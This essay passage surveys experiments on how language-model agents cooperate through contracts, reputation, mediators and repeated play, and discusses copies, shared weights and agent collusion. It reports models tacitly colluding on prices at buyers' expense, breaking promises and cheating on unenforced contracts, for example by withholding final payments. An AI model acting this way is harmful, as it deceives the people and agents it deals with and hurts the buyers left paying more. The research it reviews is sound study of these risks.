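In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models several ways to cooperate and told each to maximize its own points. One of their games is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that anyone who defects gives the other 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

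The models wrote such contracts themselves, voted on them and decided whether to accept the winning contract. If they all accepted, the game enforced the payments. The table averages results over four games, on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common.

| What the players could use | Average | After selection |
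|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| The partner's past record | 32% | |
| That record plus the records of past partners | 23% | |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these mechanisms except the simplest kind of record can support full cooperation among rational players who look far enough ahead. But the models did much better with enforceable agreements than with reputations. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from 2025, in which models acting as employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust.

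These games are nearly the easiest case for the contract argument. A point is worth the same to every player and any player can transfer points, so Gorman's condition holds and the group can rank outcomes by total points. The players can agree on the best outcome without first deciding how much weight to give each player's utility.

Repeated play also lets agents take joint gains without contracts or side payments. Competing sellers, for example, can keep prices high because each knows that a price cut will bring retaliation. Economists call this tacit collusion. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that language models setting prices for rival sellers reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. The sellers gained at the buyers' expense. A group of agents can thus act more like one maximizer while the market that contains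 them becomes less efficient.

Contracts are harder to write when the world is more complicated. Wyse and colleagues had pairs of identical models move across a board of red and blue squares. One player held mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, and each step used up a chip of the square's color. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left. Players could promise to use their own chips for each other's steps, but on average they broke 32% of these promises. When they could also sign a contract that a computer program enforced, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

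On some boards Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not. Suppose Red would score 70 alone and Blue 0. If Red paid for one of Blue's steps, and Blue in return paid for two of Red's on another equally short route, Red would score 75 and Blue 65. Without contracts, no model left both players better off than they would have been alone on any of these boards. Enforced contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly raise Red's. The models tended to agree on even exchanges, although Red could have asked for more.

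Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract on boards where each player needed the other. Both players reached the goal in 79% of games with program-enforced contracts, 61% with no contract, and 46% when the contract was their conversation, as interpreted by another model. Players often thought the conversation had settled everything and turned down trades they still needed.

In all these games, something enforced the contracts. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed the enforcement in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. Models played a caterer and a customer who agree on deliveries and payments over eleven weeks, while ingredients may spoil and prices may change. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract, and about 85% of the contracts would benefit both sides if both kept them. But in one of the most uncertain settings, only three of the nine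 pairings of models reached contracts that would benefit both sides on average. The models rarely specified what should happen if a delivery fell short, and a contract must cover such events to fill a gap in the parties' preferences.

The models also broke their contracts. Each played against a partner programmed to keep its word as long as the model did. The models cheated in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated most often. As a customer, it typically waited until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment. Telling models not to cheat, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced cheating to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, but the models earned less.

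### Copies, shared weights and readable code

Some features of AI agents might make agreements easier than they are for people. An agent may deal with an exact copy of itself, with the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds). So far, copying alone has not produced trust. The players in Wyse and colleagues' study all faced copies of themselves, and the share of promises they broke ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small model from Alibaba. The pairings in *CoopEval* included models matched with themselves, and recent models still defected almost every time when they had no mechanism to help them cooperate.

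More capable agents might be better at cooperating with their copies, though this is still a conjecture about how future agents will reason. Under the decision theories that Soares prefers, an agent that knows it faces a copy should keep its promise. Jørgensen and colleagues note that the right notion of rationality may differ for agents that meet copies or can read each other's weights. They also show that a group can count as one agent under one notion of rationality but not under another.

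Shared training could also give copies similar beliefs, which would remove one obstacle to a common utility function. But their beliefs may still diverge once they work for different users and receive different information.

Reading a partner's code may help less than the theory of programs that inspect each other suggests. A language model's strategy is spread over a huge number of weights, so nobody can read it as they would a short program. A trader could instead run a copy of its partner in a simulated deal and watch what the copy does. But the copy would probably need the partner's private instructions too, because Sajja and colleagues found that a few added sentences changed how often the same model cheated. A user who wanted to profit from cheating would have good reason to keep those instructions secret.

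AI agents may also find it harder than people do to build a reputation. Wyse and colleagues point out that someone can create or delete an agent at any moment, which gives others little reason to trust its promises. The poor results for reputation in *CoopEval* are consistent with this concern but don't test it, because those players kept their records throughout the game. A company that took responsibility for its agents could lend them its own reputation, as firms do for their employees.

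Developers will influence how easily agents can combine. Drexler argued that developers can prevent AI systems from colluding by making them different from one another and limiting what they can communicate. But differences can also help agents work together. The nine agents that had to spread out their requests coordinated best when each saw a different number.
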